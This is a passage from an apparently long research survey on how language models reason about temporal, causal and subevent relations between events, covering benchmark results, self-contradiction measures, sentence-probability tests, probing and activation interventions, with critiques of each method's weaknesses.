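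Models scored differently on a relation and its converse. Mixtral-8x7B scored 90% on "before" but 78% on "after", and 74% on "meets" but 59% on "met by". GPT-4o scored 91% on "before" and 96% on "after". Each score is an average over 500 questions, so the scores don't measure how often a model contradicted itself about the same two events.

The benchmark also words each question in three ways. On "finished by", GPT-4o averaged 79% across the wordings with a standard deviation of 25 points, by far its largest. One of the printed wordings asks whether "Event A" starts earlier than "Event A", apparently a typing error for "Event B". No event starts earlier than itself, so a model that read the question literally would always answer "false" and score 50%. If GPT-4o did so, the average and standard deviation imply that it scored about 93% and 94% on the other two wordings. The large spread is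 therefore probably due to the faulty question rather than to inconsistency in the model.

Most models scored lower when the questions called the events "Event A" and "Event B" instead of naming them. Islakoglu and Kalo suggest that models partly rely on remembered facts about the real events. But GPT-4o's scores on "before" and "after" hardly changed, while its score on "overlapped by" fell from 84% to 55%. Models may instead be mixing up two events with such similar names, which would matter most for relations that require comparing several dates.

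Some of the lowest scores mostly reflect output format. Gemma2-9B scored 9% and Llama3.1-8B scored 13%, far below chance, because they often failed to answer "true" or "false" as instructed. Both scored 75% when prompted to reason step by step and given 512 tokens instead of 64. The same change lowered GPT-4o's score from 87% to 65%. The benchmark cut off answers that exceeded the limit, which may have removed some correct conclusions.

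### Conflicts between different relations

A model can also contradict itself by giving one pair of events incompatible temporal, causal and subevent labels. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Large Language Models in Event Relation Logical Prediction*, wrote 11 rules about which labels can go together. In their example, ChatGPT breaks a rule by labelling a fire and a collapse as simultaneous and also labelling one as the cause of the other. In a pilot with 50 samples from MAVEN-ERE, 63% of ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent.

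Some of these rules are closer to labelling conventions than to logic. MAVEN-ERE allows a causal label only when one event comes before the other or partly overlaps it. Someone who thinks a cause can be simultaneous with its effect would break the rule without contradicting themselves.

The team tried three kinds of remedy: having models write out rules as they reasoned, drawing on the list of 11 rules, and fine-tuning models on made-up chains of relations. The table compares two methods that use the list. One put all the rules in the prompt, and the other used a program to find sets of labels that obey the rules and pick one at random. The inconsistency score is the share of label combinations that break a rule. Each pair of events has four labels, including one for coreference, so there are six combinations of two labels.

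| GPT-4 on MAVEN-ERE | Micro-F1 (%) | Inconsistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 29.3 | 50.7 |
| Rules in the prompt | 37.3 | 8.3 |
| Program resolves conflicts | 17.0 | 0 |

The program removed every conflict but made the answers much worse. If a model correctly labels the fire as the cause but wrongly calls the events simultaneous, the program can restore consistency by deleting the correct label. When the prompt includes the rules, the model can reread the passage to decide which label to change. GPT-4, now an old model, gained 8 points that way.

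### Labelling every pair in a story

In October 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues tested five models on complete timelines. Each model received a story with a list of its events and had to use Allen's 13 relations to fill in a grid with one row and one column for each event. The grid covers every pair twice, so if the storm came before the festival, the cell for the storm and the festival should contain "before" and the cell for the festival and the storm should contain "after". The researchers scored one half of the grid against their answer key and used the other half to check for contradictions.

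The 360 stories contain 101,880 pairs of events. Always answering "before" gives the accuracy of 60.7% and the macro-F1 of 0.058 mentioned earlier. The F1 for "before" is

2 × 0.607 ÷ (1 + 0.607) = 0.755,

because the model gives the label to every pair and it is true of 60.7% of them. The other 12 relations score zero, so macro-F1 is 0.755 ÷ 13 = 0.058.

| | Accuracy, all pairs (%) | Macro-F1 | Pairs answered (%) | Accuracy, answered pairs (%) |
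|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.2 | 0.270 | 60.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.0 | 0.215 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 32.8 | 0.128 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 20.2 | 0.119 | 34.5 | 58.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.1 | 0.003 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Always "before" | 60.7 | 0.058 | 100 | 60.7 |

Several of these are small or cheap variants, and the whole experiment cost less than $9. The results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

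No model beats the "always before" baseline on accuracy over all pairs, mainly because of formatting errors. If a row had one symbol too many or too few, the scoring program could not match its symbols to events, so it discarded the row and counted all its pairs as wrong. DeepSeek answered 60.0% of pairs and got 75.3% of those right, which gives the 45.2% in the table.

Long stories caused most of the missing answers. A story with eight events needs 56 labels, while the longest, with 78 events, needs 6,006. DeepSeek answered at least 96.8% of pairs in stories with up to 15 events, but only 33.6% in those with more than 40. Its accuracy on answered pairs also fell, from 82% to 69%, so length made it harder to identify the relations as well as to format the answers.

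### Recovering the discarded rows

Sakhawat and colleagues later wrote a second program to recover part of each discarded row. Suppose a row should have five labels but has six: before, before, before, during, before, before. The program lines up the labels with the events twice, once from the left and once from the right, and keeps those on which the two readings agree:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Event 5 |
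|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | before | before | before | during | before |
| From the right | before | before | during | before | before |
| Kept | before | before | – | – | before |

It then fills remaining gaps from the other half of the grid. If the cell for the festival and the storm contains "after", the missing cell for the storm and the festival becomes "before".

This raised DeepSeek's coverage from 60% to 84% and its accuracy over all pairs to 63%, about the same as always answering "before". GPT-6-Luna rose from 35% to 58%. Macro-F1 improved less, to 0.301 for DeepSeek and 0.243 for GPT-6-Luna. One reason may be that the two readings agree mainly where a label repeats, so the program recovers more of the common labels than of the rare ones.

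Each model answered a different set of pairs, mostly from shorter stories, so accuracy on answered pairs is also an imperfect measure of reasoning. On the 22,665 pairs that the four better models all answered, DeepSeek scored 81%, GPT-6-Luna 79%, Qwen 64% and Gemini 61%. Always answering "before" would score 62%, close to the results for Qwen and Gemini.

### Contradictions within a timeline

The models differ greatly in how often the two halves of their grids contradict each other. For grids in which the model labelled every pair, the last column below gives the share that some real sequence of events could satisfy.

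| | Pairs with contradictory labels (%) | Complete timelines that are possible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3 | 88 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4 | 62 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 21.3 | 33 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 37.6 | 17 |
| Answer key | – | 91 |

Mistral-Nemo contradicted itself on 90% of the few pairs it labelled twice. Picking each label at random from the 13 would give 92%.

DeepSeek is about 20 times less likely than GPT-6-Luna to contradict itself on a pair, but only slightly more accurate. A model can be wrong without contradicting itself if it places one event at the wrong time. For example, if it moves the storm to the day after the festival, its labels for how the storm relates to the festival, the speech and the song will all be wrong but consistent with one another.

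The answer key contains contradictions too. In 32 stories, one event is labelled as meeting a second, the second as meeting a third, and the first as also meeting the third. The first must come before the third, because the second takes up time between them, so a model that correctly answers "before" loses a point. Sakhawat and colleagues have not measured agreement between annotators, so nobody knows how well a careful human reader would score. Merging "meets" with "before", and its converse with "after", did not change the ranking of the models.

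### Overlaps and flashbacks

No model scored above 0.07 F1 on "overlaps" or "overlapped by", while DeepSeek scored 0.65 on "before" and about 0.4 on the two relations in which one event contains the other. To recognise an overlap, a reader has to know that the earlier event was still going on when the later one began, and stories rarely include that detail. In 84% of DeepSeek's errors on "overlaps", only one of the four comparisons between the events' start and end points was wrong. People also find end points hard to judge, as the trial behind MATRES showed, so some overlaps in the answer key may be uncertain.

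Flashbacks are the other weak point. Reverse telling had no significant effect in the analysis that controlled for the true relation, but that control hides part of the effect because it also removes the influence of the order in which the prompt lists the events. Among pairs whose relation is "before" or "after", the relation is "after" exactly when the list names the later event first.

A further analysis separated the order in which events were listed from the order in which they were told. DeepSeek was right on 91% to 92% of answered before-and-after pairs when at most one order was misleading, but on 74% when both were. GPT-6-Luna showed a similar drop, to 71%. Gemini's accuracy fell to 38% or lower whenever the list order was misleading, regardless of the order of telling. Sakhawat and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemini relies on the list order. A habit of answering "before"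 would produce the same result, since the right answer is "after" for every pair with a misleading list order.

### Why enforcing consistency barely helped

Sakhawat and colleagues also used a program to turn each grid into a possible timeline while keeping as many of the model's labels as it could. For the four better models, accuracy over all pairs rose by 6 to 14 points. Nearly all of the gain came from filling cells that the model had left empty. On the pairs that a model had answered, accuracy rose by at most 2.5 points, and for DeepSeek it changed by less than 0.1 points.

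Writing "before" in every empty cell worked better than the consistent timeline. It brought DeepSeek to 70% rather than 59%, and Qwen to 59% rather than 30%.

The program cannot identify which label in a contradiction is wrong. In the example of the storm, the festival and the speech, changing any one of the three answers removes the conflict, but only one change is correct. Of the answered labels that the program changed, between 22% and 55% went from wrong to right, depending on the model. The program also cannot correct a misplaced event whose relations all agree. A measure of the model's confidence in each label might help, because the program could then change the least certain one.

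### Repeating the question

Models can also be tested on whether they keep giving the right answer when a question is repeated. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this in November 2026 with elementary questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a group counted only if all 16 answers were right, four for each variant.

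If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in certain questions. The comparison with event relations is loose, because only two of the 136 groups test causal reasoning, none tests calculations with dates, and most of the errors involve seeing what is in a picture. The benchmark does show that even models much stronger than those tested on event relations here can score near 100% on a single try and still give unreliable answers.

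### What a contradiction proves

Two conflicting answers prove an error only if the question means the same thing both times. For example, a model's answers that the festival came before the speech and that the speech took place during the festival contradict each other if "before" means that the festival had ended before the speech began. Under the MATRES convention, which compares only starting points, both answers can be right.

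When the meaning is fixed, at least one of two contradictory labels must be wrong. Qwen gave contradictory labels to 37.6% of the pairs it labelled twice, so at least 18.8% of all the labels it gave to those pairs are wrong, regardless of the answer key.

The true error rate can be far higher than this minimum. For DeepSeek the minimum is 0.15%, but about 25% of its answers differ from the answer key. A program that orders events as the story mentions them never contradicts itself, so its minimum is zero, but it gets about 40% of the pairs wrong on the same 360 stories.

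## Evidence from sentence probabilities and from inside models

Tests that ask questions can underestimate a model's understanding of how two events are related, because the model may tend to answer "yes" or fail to answer in the required format. To avoid these problems, researchers can skip the questions and compare the probabilities a model gives to different sentences, or examine the numbers it computes while processing them. Both methods need access to the workings of a model, so the studies below used open models, most of them small.

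### Comparing the probabilities of two sentences

The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities that a model gives to each word in turn:

P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × ...

To test a model's knowledge of events, a researcher writes two versions of a text that differ in one respect and checks whether the model gives the more sensible version a higher probability. Random guessing would be right half the time.

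The result depends on which versions the researcher compares. Suppose one context is "The festival took place after the storm" and the other is "The festival took place before the storm". Each continues with "The choir sang on a wet stage" or "The choir sang on a dry stage". A model might give the last part of the text these invented probabilities:

| | After the storm | Before the storm |
|---|---|---|
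| Wet stage | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Dry stage | 0.002 | 0.004 |

If the researcher compares the two endings within each context, the model gives "wet" the higher probability both times and gets one of the two right. Writers seldom mention that a stage is dry, so "dry stage" is unlikely in either context. If the researcher instead compares the same ending across the two contexts, the model gets both right, because "wet" is more probable after the storm and "dry" is more probable before it. The rarity of "dry stage" no longer matters because the same words appear on both sides of the comparison.

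Probabilities can reveal knowledge that a model's answer doesn't show. This model would usually complete the "before" version with "wet", even though the order of events affected the probabilities it assigned. The method also works on base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

The matched design still allows a model to pass by word association, because "after the storm" may often appear near "wet" in ordinary text. Reversing the contexts to "The storm took place before the festival" and "The storm took place after the festival" would expose this, because "before" now goes with the wet stage. The test is also easy to pass, since a difference between probabilities of 0.020 and 0.019 counts as much as a large one but would hardly change what the model writes.

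### Impossible events and merely unlikely ones

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared endings within one context. They wanted to know whether models prefer possible events to impossible ones when word association points the other way. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

| Ending | Possible | Typical | Related to the topic |
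|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

The impossible endings all put a lifeless thing in a role that only a living being can fill. Each comparison used 154 sentence pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. The first experiment tested 35 base models, from families including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. Models could generally tell "doctor" from the impossible endings, but they did worse when the impossible word was related to the topic.

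The second experiment used only the models trained on Mandarin and replaced the typical ending with an unlikely one. When the possible word was unrelated and the impossible word was related, as with "guest" and "medication", every model scored at or below chance. With 154 pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so one model scoring slightly below chance is weak evidence, but the pattern held across all the models and in both languages.

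Larger models were often no better. The three smallest BLOOM models beat the two larger ones. The first Gemma models also beat their successors. Michaelov and colleagues then tested Pythia, a series of models built for studying training, in ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia generally improved with training on the other English comparisons. On pairs like "guest" and "medication", it never rose above chance, and the larger versions, if anything, got worse.

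A further analysis of the English pairs separated the effects of relatedness, typicality and word frequency. All three mattered, and leaving out frequency weakened the fit the most. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the probability measures how likely the text is rather than how likely the event is. The two sentences are identical up to the last word, so the earlier probabilities cancel and the comparison depends on "guest" or "medication" and the full stop after it. A model can give "guest" a low probability because guests have little to do with cures, even if it has learned that medications don't discover things.

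People show a similar habit. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment that used a story about visiting an art museum. The story ended with "waiting in a long ...", and people were equally unlikely to suggest "painting" or "toothbrush" as the next word, but while reading they anticipated "painting" more strongly.

The study provides little direct evidence about relations between two events, because each sentence describes one event and tests who or what can take part in it. A model could fail this test and still have learned that an arrest usually follows a crime. The warning about word association still applies, since it can outweigh a plain fact about the world even in models with billions of parameters. The researchers did not ask the models directly whether a medication can discover a cure, and they used base models, so the results don't show how a recent chat model would reply.

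### Directions that separate the possible from the impossible

People can distinguish between kinds of event that they judge equally likely. *Shades of Zero* (2025) compared chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and "yesterday" (inconceivable, because a day is not the kind of thing that can chill a drink). People could tell all four categories apart, but they rated impossible and inconceivable events as about equally likely, close to zero. A model might likewise distinguish two kinds of event without giving them different probabilities.

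Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for such distinctions in activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each word. Using sentence pairs from *Shades of Zero*, they subtracted the activation for one category from the activation for the other and averaged the differences:

direction = average of (activation for probable sentence − activation for impossible sentence).

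To classify a new pair, they measured how far each sentence lies along this direction by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in a two-number example with direction (2, −1), a sentence with activation (2, 1) scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, and one with activation (1, 3) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. The method classifies the first sentence as more probable because its score is higher.

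The team then tried these directions on three other sets of sentences, including the English ones that models had got wrong in the previous study. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions distinguished every pair of categories at least as well as sentence probabilities did. On those English sentences, the wrong sentence systematically got a higher probability, but the directions still separated the pairs reliably. Smaller models gave mixed results.

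This is consistent with the earlier finding. A model assigns a probability to "medication" before that word appears, when thousands of words are still candidates. The team measured activations at the full stop, after the model had processed the whole sentence. So a model may represent an event as impossible after reading about it, even though it did not use that knowledge to rule the word out beforehand.

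The directions also matched people's judgements better. The team fitted a simple formula to predict what share of people would call an event possible, using either the positions along three directions or the sentence's probability. The table gives some of the actual shares, with the predictions based on Gemma-2-9B:

| Event | People who call it possible (%) | Predicted from directions (%) | Predicted from sentence probability (%) |
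|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97 | 94 | 62 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| Staying awake for five days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| Staying awake for five years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

The comparison slightly favours the directions because they provide three numbers per sentence, while the probability provides one. However, three random directions also did worse than these, so the extra numbers cannot fully explain the difference.

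### Why a readable relation may not be a used one

Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a label, such as which of two events came first. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain enough information to recover the label. The model may still not use that information when it answers.

When the harbour story is told out of order ("The mayor fetched a megaphone. The loudspeakers had gone dead."), the word "had" leaves some trace in the activations. A probe trained on many such passages can learn that this trace means the event told second happened first. The model itself might still answer from the order of telling and get it wrong, in which case the probe has worked out the relation and the model has not.

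One precaution is to check that the probe hasn't simply memorised its examples. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) did this for probes of temporal horizon, the stretch of time a prompt is about. Random directions and probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, so the real probes were detecting something in the activations, though it could still have been a word. In all seven models, probes worked best at an earlier layer when a phrase in the prompt signalled the time span than when the prompt only implied it. For Gemma2-2B, the best layer was the first of 26 in the explicit case and about the tenth in the implicit one. A probe for "before" that works best in the first layers may similarly be detecting the word "before" in the passage.

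Probes for temporal relations may also be picking up position in the text. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads whose activations follow the order of segments in a long text, both when the model first reads them and when it later retrieves them. That is the order in which events are told, and it matches the order in which they happened often enough that a probe using only position would look fairly good at temporal relations. Testing the probe only on flashbacks, where the two orders differ, would show whether it relies on position.

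Correlations across models have a similar weakness. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how neatly a model's activations arrange days, months and years along a line. In widely used languages, models with a neater arrangement also had higher average scores across date arithmetic, time zone conversion and temporal relation extraction. But a generally better model would probably do well on both measures, and the average does not show how strong the link is for relations between events.

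### Changing the activations

An intervention changes an activation and checks whether the model's output changes with it. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, for example the original story and an altered one in which the answer is different. The researcher then repeats the altered run with one activation copied from the original:

effect = (patched − altered) ÷ (original − altered).

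Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for the original story and 0.1 for the altered one, and copying one activation from the original raises the altered story's probability to 0.7. The effect is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, or three quarters of the difference.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims", whereas probing finds correlations. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) treats a patching result as evidence that a component contributes in one setup, not as a full explanation of how the model reaches its answer. The second reading is safer because an activation can matter either because it encodes the order of two events or because it encodes the question, and patching it would have a large effect in both cases.

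The choice of output to measure also matters. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) altered activations linked to relations between words, such as opposites or a category and its members, and reported the effects on a probe's predictions. These effects help locate the information the probe relies on, but do not show that the model's own answers would change.

Lepori and colleagues changed what models wrote by adding their directions for improbable, impossible and inconceivable events to the models' activations. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B on 30 sentence openings. For "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma's usual completions included "spoon" and "bottle of milk". With the direction for impossible events, they included "video game" and "snake". The unaltered models assigned lower probability to text written with the direction for impossible events than with the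 one for improbable events, and lower still with the one for inconceivable events.

The team calls this evidence preliminary, and it lacks an important control, which is to add random directions of matching lengths. That would show how much of the effect is due to disruption alone, since any large change to a model's activations can make its text stranger, and the three directions may differ in length. Some completions also didn't fit the intended category. With the direction for inconceivable events, Llama's completions for "Someone hit the ball with a" still included "bat".

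### Interventions on event relations

Few interventions deal with relations between events. One, described earlier, adjusted how strongly a model attends to words such as "before". Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Oriented and Analogy-Based Methods for Locating and Editing ...*, studied temporal, causal and subevent relations in Flan-T5-large, a small model that encodes a prompt and then generates an answer. They asked it yes-or-no questions about these relations, added noise to the prompts, and restored one component at a time to see which most affected the answer.

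When the right answer was "yes", the largest effects in the encoder came at the words "temporal", "causal" and "relation" in the question, rather than at the words for the events. When it was "no", they came at the word "Is". Tang and colleagues propose that the encoder collects information about the relation at these words and the rest of the model uses it to infer the answer. The same result would appear if these components mainly carried information about the type of question. We can't tell which explanation is right from the location of the effects, because the largest ones came in the 16th to 19th layers, where the activation at one word can already hold information from the rest of the prompt.

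The way they measured effects raises a further doubt. For related events, an effect meant that restoring a component made "yes" more likely. For unrelated events, it meant that restoring the component made "no" less likely, which moves the model away from the right answer. Both changes favour "yes", so the components may carry the model's general tendency to report a relation. That tendency was strong. On pairs of events from the same sentence in MAVEN-ERE, the model found 98% of the causal pairs, but only 18% of the pairs it called causal were actually causal.

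Asking about each pair in both directions would help to separate the explanations. If a component represents which event was the cause, it should make "yes" more likely for "Did the storm cause the flooding?" but not for "Did the flooding cause the storm?", whereas a component that raises the probability of "yes" in general would do so for both questions.

The team then edited the weights of the components they had located, so that the model would say "no" to unrelated pairs while still saying "yes" to related ones. These are the results of the encoder edit on causal pairs within a sentence:

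| | Precision, before (%) | Recall, before (%) | F1, before (%) | Precision, after (%) | Recall, after (%) | F1, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventStoryLine | 17.8 | 96.6 | 30.1 | 26.5 | 65.7 | 37.8 |
| Causal-TimeBank | 3.2 | 94.0 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 27.9 | 9.5 |
| MAVEN-ERE | 17.7 | 98.4 | 30.1 | 28.1 | 48.6 | 35.6 |

The edited model answers "yes" less often, and a larger share of its "yes" answers are correct. This shows that the components affect answers about causes, but not that the edit improved inference. The unedited model may already have given "yes" a higher probability for real causes than for false ones. If so, requiring a higher probability before counting its answer as "yes" could produce a similar gain without the edit, which would be easy to test.

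A second method computes the edit for one task from the edits for three others, as in an analogy where A is to B as C is to D:

edit for D = edit for C − α × (edit for A − edit for B),

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. It raised F1 on subevents from 11.2% to 17.7% on HiEve and from 6.6% to 12.6% on MAVEN-ERE. GPT-4 scored about 10% on each. The method's headline scores on the causal pairs are flattering, because they take the best of four versions separately for each dataset. Temporal relations have no scores after editing, since the method handles only yes-or-no answers and the temporal datasets use more labels.
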